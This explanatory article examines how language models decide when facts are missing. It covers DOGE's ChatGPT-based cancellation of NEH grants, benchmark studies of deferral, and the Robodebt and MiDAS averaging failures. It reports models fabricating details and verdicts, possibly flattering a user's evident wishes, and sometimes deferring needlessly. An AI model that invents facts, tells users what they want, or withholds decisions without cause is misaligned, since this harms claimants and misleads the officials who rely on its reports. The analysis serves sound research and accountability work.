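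Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they did not look at the applications, the NEH's assessments of them or the projects' websites, and that he thought the description was thorough. Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

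Almost every part of this prompt favoured a "Yes". A project can relate "at all" to DEI through a single word in its description. ChatGPT had no way to answer that the description was too short to tell, and 120 characters leave room for about 20 words of explanation. The most serious flaw was that Fox's prompt did not define DEI. Without a definition to check the facts against, neither ChatGPT nor anyone else could have worked out which facts were missing.

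ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also linked DEI to an edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome, which would contribute "to understanding Roman history and law", and to old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It summarised a project on the history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, then added "#DEI" without naming any connection. That answer was nearly 180 characters long, so it also exceeded the character limit.

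Two projects about veterans show what could change ChatGPT's answer. One planned discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project would recognise their contributions. The other planned discussions of war literature for veterans and serving troops, with separate sessions for the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans".

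Longer files would not have prevented most of these errors. The description of the Roman laws was enough for anyone with an ordinary definition of DEI to answer "No". The full application mattered more when the answer depended on how a project would treat its subject. For example, one flagged proposal aimed to connect humanities courses with students' careers, and its description mentioned "underserved students". The application could have shown how much of the work concerned those students.

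McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This was conjecture, and the "No" for the West Texas project shows that ChatGPT did not always supply such a reason.

### From the spreadsheet to the termination letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH's own ratings. He sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the explanations. On 1 April McDonald replied that DOGE should let funding continue for projects whose rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

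Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but according to McMahon, neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he said several did not identify any DEI component and one mischaracterised the grant. He could have raised these objections in April with the full application beside each explanation, but by then DOGE was pressing him to move faster and had the final say.

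DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden. Between 1 and 3 April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Of these, 1,057 ended solely because the review had labelled them as DEI, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT could end a grant. Several hundred others ended without that label, even where ChatGPT had answered "No", because DOGE also wanted to cancel grants from the previous administration.

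DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters under McDonald's name. The letters used standard wording about the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, and did not explain what was wrong with the individual project. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft four weeks before the grant was due to start. She said in her complaint the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to do the work.

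### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had cancelled grants over views it associated with DEI and over their link to the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Finally, Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. The court found that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald had only allowed it to use his name, although MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (2026)*, an online summary of the case, says he cancelled the grants on information from subordinates.

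McMahon's ruling depended on why the government had ended the grants, not on whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, though she mocked many of them. The terminations would have been unlawful even if every grant had been classified correctly. When government lawyers argued that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether DOGE had classified it properly, she replied, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct."

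The grantees had also claimed that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, a court can overturn a decision if the agency ignored relevant information or gave no satisfactory explanation. This was their closest claim to the question of whether an agency may judge a grant from a short description. McMahon did not decide the claim, because the grantees had already won the same relief on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it.

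The government maintained that the terminations were lawful. Its lawyers said that the cuts carried out the president's directives, removed DEI grants and reduced discretionary spending, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). They also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context and inform the rationale.

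McMahon rejected this distinction between the government and its software. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project," she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. Fox had also endorsed some of them under oath. Asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War counted as DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race".

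The court ordered the government to rescind the termination letters and notify every affected recipient, and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The order does not require immediate payment, and grantees may have to sue in a different court to enforce a contractual right to the money. The day after the ruling, Collins reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), a hearing set for 29 May 2026 concerned a separate appeal by the plaintiffs over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which this judgment did not cover.

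## How models answer when facts are missing, and why

Neither spending review was an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of each error came from the missing text, the instructions or the model. Researchers can separate these by taking a case with a known answer, removing a fact that the answer depends on, and giving a model the rest. The model should then defer, and they can count how often it does.

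### The Colorado unemployment questions

Afane and colleagues built the test that comes closest to an agency's own work. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment insurance law, working with the state's labour department, which gave them access to its training materials and the guide its adjudicators follow. The questions cover workers who quit, workers dismissed for misconduct and the rule that claimants must be available for work, and some ask about the law in general. In 56% of the questions, the researchers withheld one to four facts that the answer depended on.

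One question concerns a worker who was fired for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. Five legal requirements apply to the claim. Models reached the correct outcome when the question included facts about all five, but standard models still ruled on the claim after the researchers removed the facts about one.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, and two Google products, Gemini 3 and the document-analysis tool NotebookLM. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval. In the baseline prompt, the researchers described the system as an expert on Colorado unemployment law and told it to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". They did not mention that the system could defer.

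| System | Correct on all questions | Correct on complete questions | Deferred on incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 54% | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 48% | 90% | 15% |
| NotebookLM | 44% | 90% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 84% | 8% |

On average, the systems deferred on only 15% of the incomplete questions. A program that answered "inconclusive" every time would have scored 56% overall, higher than any of the four systems. NotebookLM would have scored 90% on a test with only complete questions, which would have hidden the problem.

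The systems deferred more often when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred 70% of the time when four facts were missing, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred 7% of the time when only one was. A question that lacks one fact looks much like a complete one, and a busy official is probably also least likely to question a file that is nearly complete.

Sonnet 4.5 mostly erred against the claimant. It ruled the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. It deferred in about 11 and presumably approved the other 34 or so. The balance between unwarranted denials and approvals varied by model. On complete questions, the four systems correctly judged 90–96% of ineligible claimants but only 75–91% of eligible ones, so some may lean towards denial even with all the facts.

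The 15% average comes from a prompt that asked for a clear determination, so it isn't a fixed property of these models. GPT 5.2 deferred on 90% of the incomplete questions when told to answer "inconclusive" if critical facts were missing, but it then got fewer of the complete questions right. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the test covers only one state's law.

The researchers also made every gap by deleting facts from a finished scenario. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is in dispute. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that legal benchmarks generally use facts that a legal expert has already selected and ordered. In a survey they cite, US federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave out important facts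 or bury them in a long narrative. The Colorado questions cannot show whether a model would miss more gaps in an account like that or ask more questions because the account is so obviously muddled.

Whether a question counts as "complete" depends on convention. A later version of the prompt told the models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the question stated otherwise. This suggests that some questions labelled complete did not mention these points. A very strict reader could have deferred on those questions and lost marks.

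### Other kinds of question

Models also answer too readily outside benefit law. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern something nobody knows. Others lack a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. The researchers created more of this last kind by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

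The models almost always recognised questions that nobody can answer, but they almost never abstained on one set of medical questions. Among versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), size made almost no difference to how often they abstained.

These scores count more responses as abstentions than an adjudicator would. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or added caveats, but a denial letter with a caveat is still a denial. Another model marked the responses, and its marks matched those of human markers on 88% of a sample.

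Retrieval does not solve the problem either. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information for a definite answer. For example, a passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

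The larger models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often erred or abstained even with sufficient context. The leading models still gave the right answer 35–62% of the time without sufficient context. An agency that checked only whether answers were correct would count these as successes, even though the documents did not support them.

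A useful deferral also names the missing fact, and that is a separate skill. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, gave models problems that lacked exactly one piece of information and asked them to pick the right question from a list. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many are left. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

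y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The problem is underspecified because the known values and the rules do not determine y. Li and colleagues call a set of facts sufficient if knowing them would determine the answer, and the best request is for the smallest such set. That set contains only x₀ here, and only who pays for the heating in Ms Ortiz's claim.

When facts were missing, leading models chose the right question to ask more than 80% of the time in school-level maths, but less than half the time in logic and planning. The comparison is uneven because the maths problems offered three or four options on average and the others around 40. The models often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve with all the facts. In the planning problems, they rarely chose "not sure" when it was an option.

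Together with the Colorado results, this suggests a difficulty for agencies. A file missing four facts is easier to recognise as incomplete than a file missing one, but harder to complete, because the model has to find four right questions instead of one.

Models can also defer when they should decide. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests this with medical scoring systems, in which a doctor adds up points for a patient's signs and test results. Suppose there are five signs worth one point each, and treatment starts at three points. A patient with three confirmed signs qualifies whatever the other two tests show, but a patient with two confirmed and three unknown may or may not qualify. Recent models sometimes concluded too early and sometimes deferred needlessly. They could explain the scoring rules correctly and performed well with complete information, so ignorance of the rules does not explain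 the errors.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in the same models, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked. In one condition, a model read the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. In the other, it read only the unrelated passages. It could answer "not enough information" in both conditions. The table compares two sizes of Qwen 3.5, an openly available model, and the second row was calculated from the study's published counts.

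| | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict although the evidence was gone | 43 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Answered "not enough information" when the evidence was there and the fact-checkers had reached another verdict | 60 of 255 | 113 of 255 |

The larger model gave half as many verdicts without evidence as the smaller one, but deferred needlessly almost twice as often. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models did not really distinguish cases with enough evidence from cases without it, and differed only in how readily they decided. In one case, the claim named two men who went to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the pair and their sentence without naming them. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one deferred because the names were missing. An official might reasonably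 do either, depending on how much proof the rule requires.

The two versions of Qwen decided without evidence in 14% and 7% of cases, far less often than the Colorado systems did. They had an explicit option to defer, and the researchers removed all the relevant evidence, which is easier to notice than one missing fact. The models are small, though, and the researchers ran them in compressed form with reasoning switched off.

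### Results from newer models

Fewer studies cover the models released in 2026, and they disagree on how well those models defer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message and examined how models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded. GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for mild postpartum depression without mentioning that clinical information might be missing. In another response, the model noted that the question seemed to be cut off, but still guessed what the user had meant to ask and answered with a firm "no".

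A panel of judges put Opus 4.8's failure rate at 8%, the lowest in that comparison. In one run of 50 questions, the model had no serious cases of answering a cut-off question confidently. The study also found that how safe a model appeared depended on the choice of judge, so a low rate from one panel may not hold with another.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents, which are models that can act through other software, such as by sending an email. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a medical record without asking for missing details, even though one of the instructions broke off. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake by asking for a customer's account number it didn't need, since it already had the order number. These individual cases don't show how common either error is.

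Some recent models probably decide prematurely less often than those in the Colorado test, and a September 2026 test of agents found few premature answers. But these studies use different tasks and definitions of failure, so their rates cannot show how much models have changed. The obvious check is to run the Colorado questions on current models. Afane and colleagues have published the questions but cannot release the state's guide, so outsiders could repeat only part of the test.

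### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination partly to how developers score models. After the initial training, developers adjust a model to improve its answers, and they judge progress largely by its results on well-known benchmarks. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

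Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The expected score for deferring is 0. The expected score for a guess is p, its probability of being right, so guessing is never worse than deferring and is better whenever p is above 0. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question should guess for the same reason.

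Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test would state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering then becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

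Suppose 70% of tenants with a lease like Ms Ortiz's pay for their own heating, and a model has to handle her claim without the gas bill. If wrong answers carry no penalty, granting the claim scores 0.7 on average and deferring scores 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so granting the claim scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average and the model should defer.

The penalty does not fully solve an agency's problem, because a model can be confident without evidence about the particular case. If 95% of tenants like Ms Ortiz paid for their own heating, a model could exceed the 0.9 threshold and grant her claim without seeing anything about her heating. Under the rule, her claim depends on whether she pays, and a statistic about other tenants does not establish that. Kalai and colleagues built their theory around questions with a correct answer that the model may or may not know.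 Afane and colleagues address the earlier question of whether the file allows any answer at all, so their benchmark counts a deferral as the correct answer to an incomplete question.

There is good evidence that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Many legal benchmarks have a similar bias because they contain only questions that can be decided.

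There is less evidence that this incentive changes models. Kirichenko and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a series of models with a published version from each stage of training. The models declined to answer less often after the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, and this fits the theory. But on questions with missing background facts, the sharpest drop came earlier, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few questions with missing facts. If so, a model can learn to guess by imitation before anyone rewards it for guessing.

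Changing the reward used in training can also reduce the habit. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for asking for a missing premise, giving an answer conditional on it, or abstaining. After this training, several families of models handled missing premises better and remained competitive on complete problems. The training used logical problems with facts removed, and the tests checked only a single reply, so it is unclear whether the method helps with a real case file and a claimant who has to be contacted.

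### Details filled in from elsewhere

A model can also answer an incomplete question by supplying the missing detail itself, sometimes from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that errors are likely even if that data contains no mistakes, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training can be expected to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

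Models can sometimes answer correctly from memory in tests based on public facts. In the fact-checking experiment, the smaller Qwen model gave 43 verdicts without the evidence, and 27 matched the professionals' verdicts. It may have recalled the claims from training or found a clue in the other passages. Joren and colleagues excluded questions that models could answer from memory alone and found that models still gave many correct answers from insufficient context, so partial clues can evidently also be enough for a good guess.

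Training data is less likely to supply the missing fact in a benefit claim. Ms Ortiz's heating arrangements are almost certainly not in any training data, so a model that fills the gap can draw only on what is typical of tenants or plausible in context. Its answer would be right for most applicants but wrong for those with unusual circumstances, and no one could tell from the file which group she belonged to.

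Models can also draw the missing detail from a passage about something else. In the fact-checking study, one procedure had several copies of the smaller Qwen model propose and check quotations. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages was about a prank website called React 365, and the procedure quoted it as proof that the claim was false. The quotation was genuine, so it would have passed a check that the quoted words appeared in the source.

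Some models include their assumptions in their answers, as the VA contract script's model did with the ceiling-lift contract. A reviewer who reads the justification can challenge those assumptions. An invented detail presented as part of the record is much harder to catch, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often filled in the missing background to a maths problem with such details.

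### Prompts that ask for a verdict

The prompt is the easiest cause to test because a researcher can change it without changing anything else. The Colorado prompt called for a clear determination, and Justin Fox's question about humanities grants allowed only "Yes" or "No". Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when a model should abstain, and it increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions. This result and the jump in GPT 5.2's deferrals under new instructions are strong evidence that wording accounts for part of the failure.

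Instructions do not fully explain why models answer when facts are missing, because some models answered even when their instructions allowed them to defer. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays despite having permission not to answer, the planning models seldom chose "not sure", and the Qwen models sometimes gave verdicts with no relevant evidence.

A prompt can also be incomplete. If it has no instruction for handling a missing fact, the model has to infer what the agency wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. Prompts with unstated requirements were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A model might therefore defer sensibly in an agency's trial without instructions to do so, then stop after a routine update.

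Yang and colleagues present 41.1% as the rate at which models correctly guess unstated instructions, so it should not be used to estimate how often models invent the facts of a case. Lou and Shin describe the same figure as the rate at which models silently assume facts that a user has omitted.

### Silence read as a "no"

Sonnet 4.5's 94 denials suggest that it often treated an unknown fact as an absent one. None of the incomplete cases contained anything that disqualified the worker, so the denials must have rested on something the question did not mention or on a misreading of the law. The model that reviewed the ceiling-lift contract also treated an unknown fact as absent.

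The explanation that models treat missing facts as false fits some models better than others. Afane and colleagues found that the balance of false denials and false approvals differed between models. If every model assumed that an unmentioned requirement was unmet, all of them would mostly deny claims. A model that approves an incomplete claim may be making a similar assumption in the claimant's favor, that an unmentioned problem does not exist.

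Applying the burden of proof too early could produce the same pattern. If the file does not show that a worker had good cause to quit, a model might deny the claim. The same reasoning would favour a dismissed worker whose employer has not shown misconduct. In both cases the model would be applying a real rule, but before the agency has tried to obtain the missing fact.

The published results do not separate workers who quit from workers who were dismissed, so it is unclear whether the model treated a gap in the record as a fact about what happened or applied the burden of proof. Researchers could test this with matched cases that have the same gap and differ only in who has to prove the missing fact. A model that applied the burden of proof would rule against whichever side had to prove that fact, while a model that treated the gap as a fact would reach the same view of what happened in both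 versions.

### Training for reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. One might have expected it to rise, since the steps give a model a chance to compare the rule with the file and notice missing facts.

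The researchers then varied how much one of these models, s1.1, could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Its accuracy rose when it could write more, but it got no better at abstaining on incomplete maths problems and sometimes got worse. They suggest the training rewarded definite and confident answers. Their results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and both reasoning models in the main comparison date from early 2025, so the finding may not apply to reasoning models in general.

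More recent work suggests that the effect depends on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention, but its broad measure can count an answer that presents several perspectives without naming the missing fact. An agency would need to check whether the gain extends to usable requests for information.

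Reasoning models may detect more gaps than their answers reveal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that these models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found models that expressed doubt in their written steps and then gave a definite answer. An official who receives only the final answer would not see that doubt. Reading the steps would not be a reliable fix, however, because they also contained doubts about questions the model could answer, and counting them as abstentions produced more false alarms.

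## How missing figures are filled in when money is assessed

Many decisions about money depend on an amount that may be missing from the file, such as what someone earned in a particular month. Software can still finish the calculation by substituting another number. The result looks as exact as one from a complete file, because a demand for $5,525 does not show which of its underlying figures came from evidence. The table covers a benefit that falls as income rises.

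| How the system fills the gap | Example | Effect on the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | It spreads a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights | Loses if most of the pay came while off benefit, gains if it came while on benefit |
| Carrying forward an old value | It uses last year's income for this year | Loses if income has fallen, gains if it has risen |
| Taking another number from the page | It reads the year-to-date total on a payslip as one month's pay | Loses here, but would gain if it read take-home pay as pay before tax |
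| Treating a blank as zero | It enters $0 for a field left empty | Gains if the blank is income, loses if it is a cost that the rule deducts, such as rent |
| Inventing a number | It supplies a plausible monthly wage | Could gain or lose |

A claimant who gains from a wrong figure may not keep the money, since the agency can reclaim it once it learns the true figure. Invented numbers follow no rule, so nobody can predict whom they will harm. The same number can still recur. For example, a model valued about 1,100 veterans' department contracts at $34 million each.

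When software records a blank earnings field as $0, an official can no longer tell whether the claimant earned nothing or misunderstood the question.

Estimating missing figures is sometimes appropriate. If a budget office replaces missing incomes with the average for similar claimants, its forecast of total spending may be quite accurate, because the figures that are too high offset those that are too low. An individual claimant receives only one estimate, so no other error offsets a mistake in it. In many countries, the law expressly allows tax authorities to estimate the income of someone who files no return, but the taxpayer can replace the estimate by filing.

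### Robodebt and the missing dates

Australia pays many benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. According to Services Australia, which now pays these benefits, the government ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt from early 2015 until late 2019. The scheme followed fixed rules and used no language model.

Robodebt compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared while on benefit. Employers reported a total for a period of employment, not the pay in each fortnight. If the two sources differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, gave details that did not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. Someone could therefore correctly confirm that they had earned $26,000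 in a year, and the system would use that answer to calculate a debt they did not owe.

Suppose Mr Doyle earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work. In the other 13 he earns nothing and receives a benefit of $700 a fortnight. The benefit rule disregards the first $150 of earnings in each fortnight and then reduces the payment by 50 cents for every further dollar. If the employer's report covers the whole year, averaging gives

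$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 a fortnight

$425 × 13 = $5,525

Mr Doyle owes nothing, because he had no earnings in any fortnight for which he received the benefit. The next table compares him with two other people who also earned $26,000, received the benefit for 13 fortnights and declared no earnings in that time.

| When the person earned the $26,000 | True debt | Debt from averaging |
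|---|---|---|
| Only while off benefit, like Mr Doyle | $0 | $5,525 |
| Evenly through the year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| Only while on benefit | $9,100 | $5,525 |

The person in the last row earned $2,000 a fortnight while on benefit. The rule would reduce the payment by $925, more than the full $700, so the person must repay all 13 payments. Averaging produces the same debt for all three people because the employer's total is the same. That debt is correct only for the person with steady pay, and it lets the third person keep $3,575 that the agency could have reclaimed.

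Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, analysed government data on the scheme for the Royal Commission, a public inquiry. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that averaging assumed people earned a stable income all year, which is unlikely for those without standard full-time hours. Students were particularly exposed because the Australian tax and academic years do not coincide. A student who works full time over the summer and then claims a benefit during term has much the same income pattern as Mr Doyle. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" when he warned about averaging in 2017.

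The employer's total could be accurate, but the file did not show the timing of the pay, which payslips or bank statements would have supplied. The agency first gave people a chance to provide this information, but when someone did not reply, it still did not know when they had worked. Anyone who no longer had the payslips could not easily disprove the calculation.

In *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court of Australia declared in November 2019, with the government's agreement, that a debt calculated in this way was invalid because averaged income alone could not show that the woman owed the money. The Royal Commission delivered its final report in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface, in which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology". Other evidence, such as payslips showing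 a steady wage, could have justified the averaged figure for the person in the second row. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

### MiDAS and the missing intention

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to decide claims and look for fraud. MiDAS also worked without a language model. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) relays an account from the Benefits Technology Advocacy Hub, a group that supports benefit claimants. According to the group, MiDAS averaged a person's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks, which created discrepancies with what the person had reported. It flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and gave the person 10 days to respond.

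The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) gave a milder description in a response to auditors. It said that conflicting information about an important fact allowed MiDAS to stop payments and open an issue on the claim, which established any overpayment and fraud penalty. It said MiDAS also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict. This description doesn't cover claims under the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law. It also dates from 2023, so the settings may have been different in 2013. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that in the early years the system automatically found fraud when someone failed to answer in time.

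Fraud requires an intention to mislead, which a difference between two income figures does not show. A worker may misread the form or enter pay in the wrong week. MiDAS thus filled in both the person's weekly earnings and the reason for the discrepancy. Filling in the reason cost the claimant more. Fast Company's *States are turning their public benefits systems over to AI* describes quadruple penalties and collectors who seized up to a quarter of people's wages.

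Published error rates for MiDAS range from under half to more than nine in ten. Michigan Advance reports that a state review judged 93% of 22,000 fraud findings wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000. Fast Company puts the error rate at about 70% for nearly 63,000 cases between 2013 and 2015.

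These rates probably describe different groups of cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to findings made by the computer system, so the lower rate may include cases in which staff took part. A reversal also does not prove that the person received the right amount, since an honest mistake can cause an overpayment. But even at the lowest of the three rates, nearly half of the accusations in that group were reversed on review.

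Michigan's Auditor General concluded in 2016 that the state's unemployment agency needed to tell people more clearly why it had accused them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Someone who does not know which figure is in dispute is unlikely to be able to send the document that would correct it. By 2016, employees were reviewing and issuing all fraud findings, and in 2017 the state announced refunds of nearly $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for due process violations. The state finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

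### What tests of language models measure

People wrote the rules for Robodebt, MiDAS and the veterans' department's system for survivor payments in advance, so anyone who read them could work out which claimants they would harm. A language model has no fixed rule for a missing figure unless its instructions supply one. It could use an average in one case and copy the nearest number in the next, so an auditor would have to examine the individual results.

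Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested how models handle missing financial documents. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, has 220 examples drawn from the annual reports of US public companies. Most of the tasks are questions about a report, and the rest ask for a piece of writing based on it. The researchers gave 24 models each task in several forms:

- with the right report, and the question in its original wording, with spelling mistakes, in shortened form or without financial vocabulary
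- with the right report, but with errors of the kind that scanning introduces, in up to 10% of the characters
- with a report that had nothing to do with the question
- with no report at all, as if an upload had failed

A model should answer in the first two situations and decline in the last two. Another model scored each response from 1 to 6, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptable. For the first column below, a model had to give an acceptable answer to every answerable version of a task.

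| Model | Answered acceptably in every version | Declined with the wrong report | Declined with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 51% | 22% |

o3-mini, the model that answered most reliably, gave an unacceptable response about half the time when it had no report. Its failure rate averaged 41% over the last two columns, and Kamble and colleagues describe this figure as the share of cases in which it fabricated information. The model may have recalled some of these answers from training, but the user had asked about a document the model did not have.

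To compare models on both skills, the researchers combined them in one score. If R is the share in the first column and G is the average of the other two, the score is

(1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

With β set to 0.5, the score gives more weight to declining than to answering. o3-mini, with R = 0.90 and G = 0.59, scores 0.63. Palmyra-Fin has a lower R (0.83) but a higher G (0.80), and its score of 0.81 is the highest of the 24 models. An agency that can easily correct a refusal but not a false debt would want an even smaller β.

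Models were more likely to make things up when asked to write something than when asked a question. In the two situations without a usable report, o3-mini declined 63% of the questions but only 27% of the writing tasks. This is a concern for agencies that use models to draft audit findings or decision letters, although the test's writing tasks included things like blog posts.

Scanning errors had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's share of acceptable answers stayed at 95%, while o3-mini's fell from 98% to 90%. The share for Phi-3-medium, a smaller model from Microsoft, fell from 89% to 72%. Answers were graded as a whole, so the scores do not measure how often a model misread a digit.

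The ranking should be read with some caution because Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, and the model that scored the responses belongs to the Qwen family, which also did well. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the percentages should not be used to predict what a current model would do.

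FailSafeQA also removed the entire document, whereas a benefit file is more likely to lack one payslip out of twelve. In the Colorado unemployment test, models noticed a gap less often when fewer facts were missing, so the models in FailSafeQA might do worse with a single missing figure than they did with no report. FailSafeQA included no payment or debt calculations, so it cannot show whether a model would average the other eleven payslips, enter a zero or request the twelfth.

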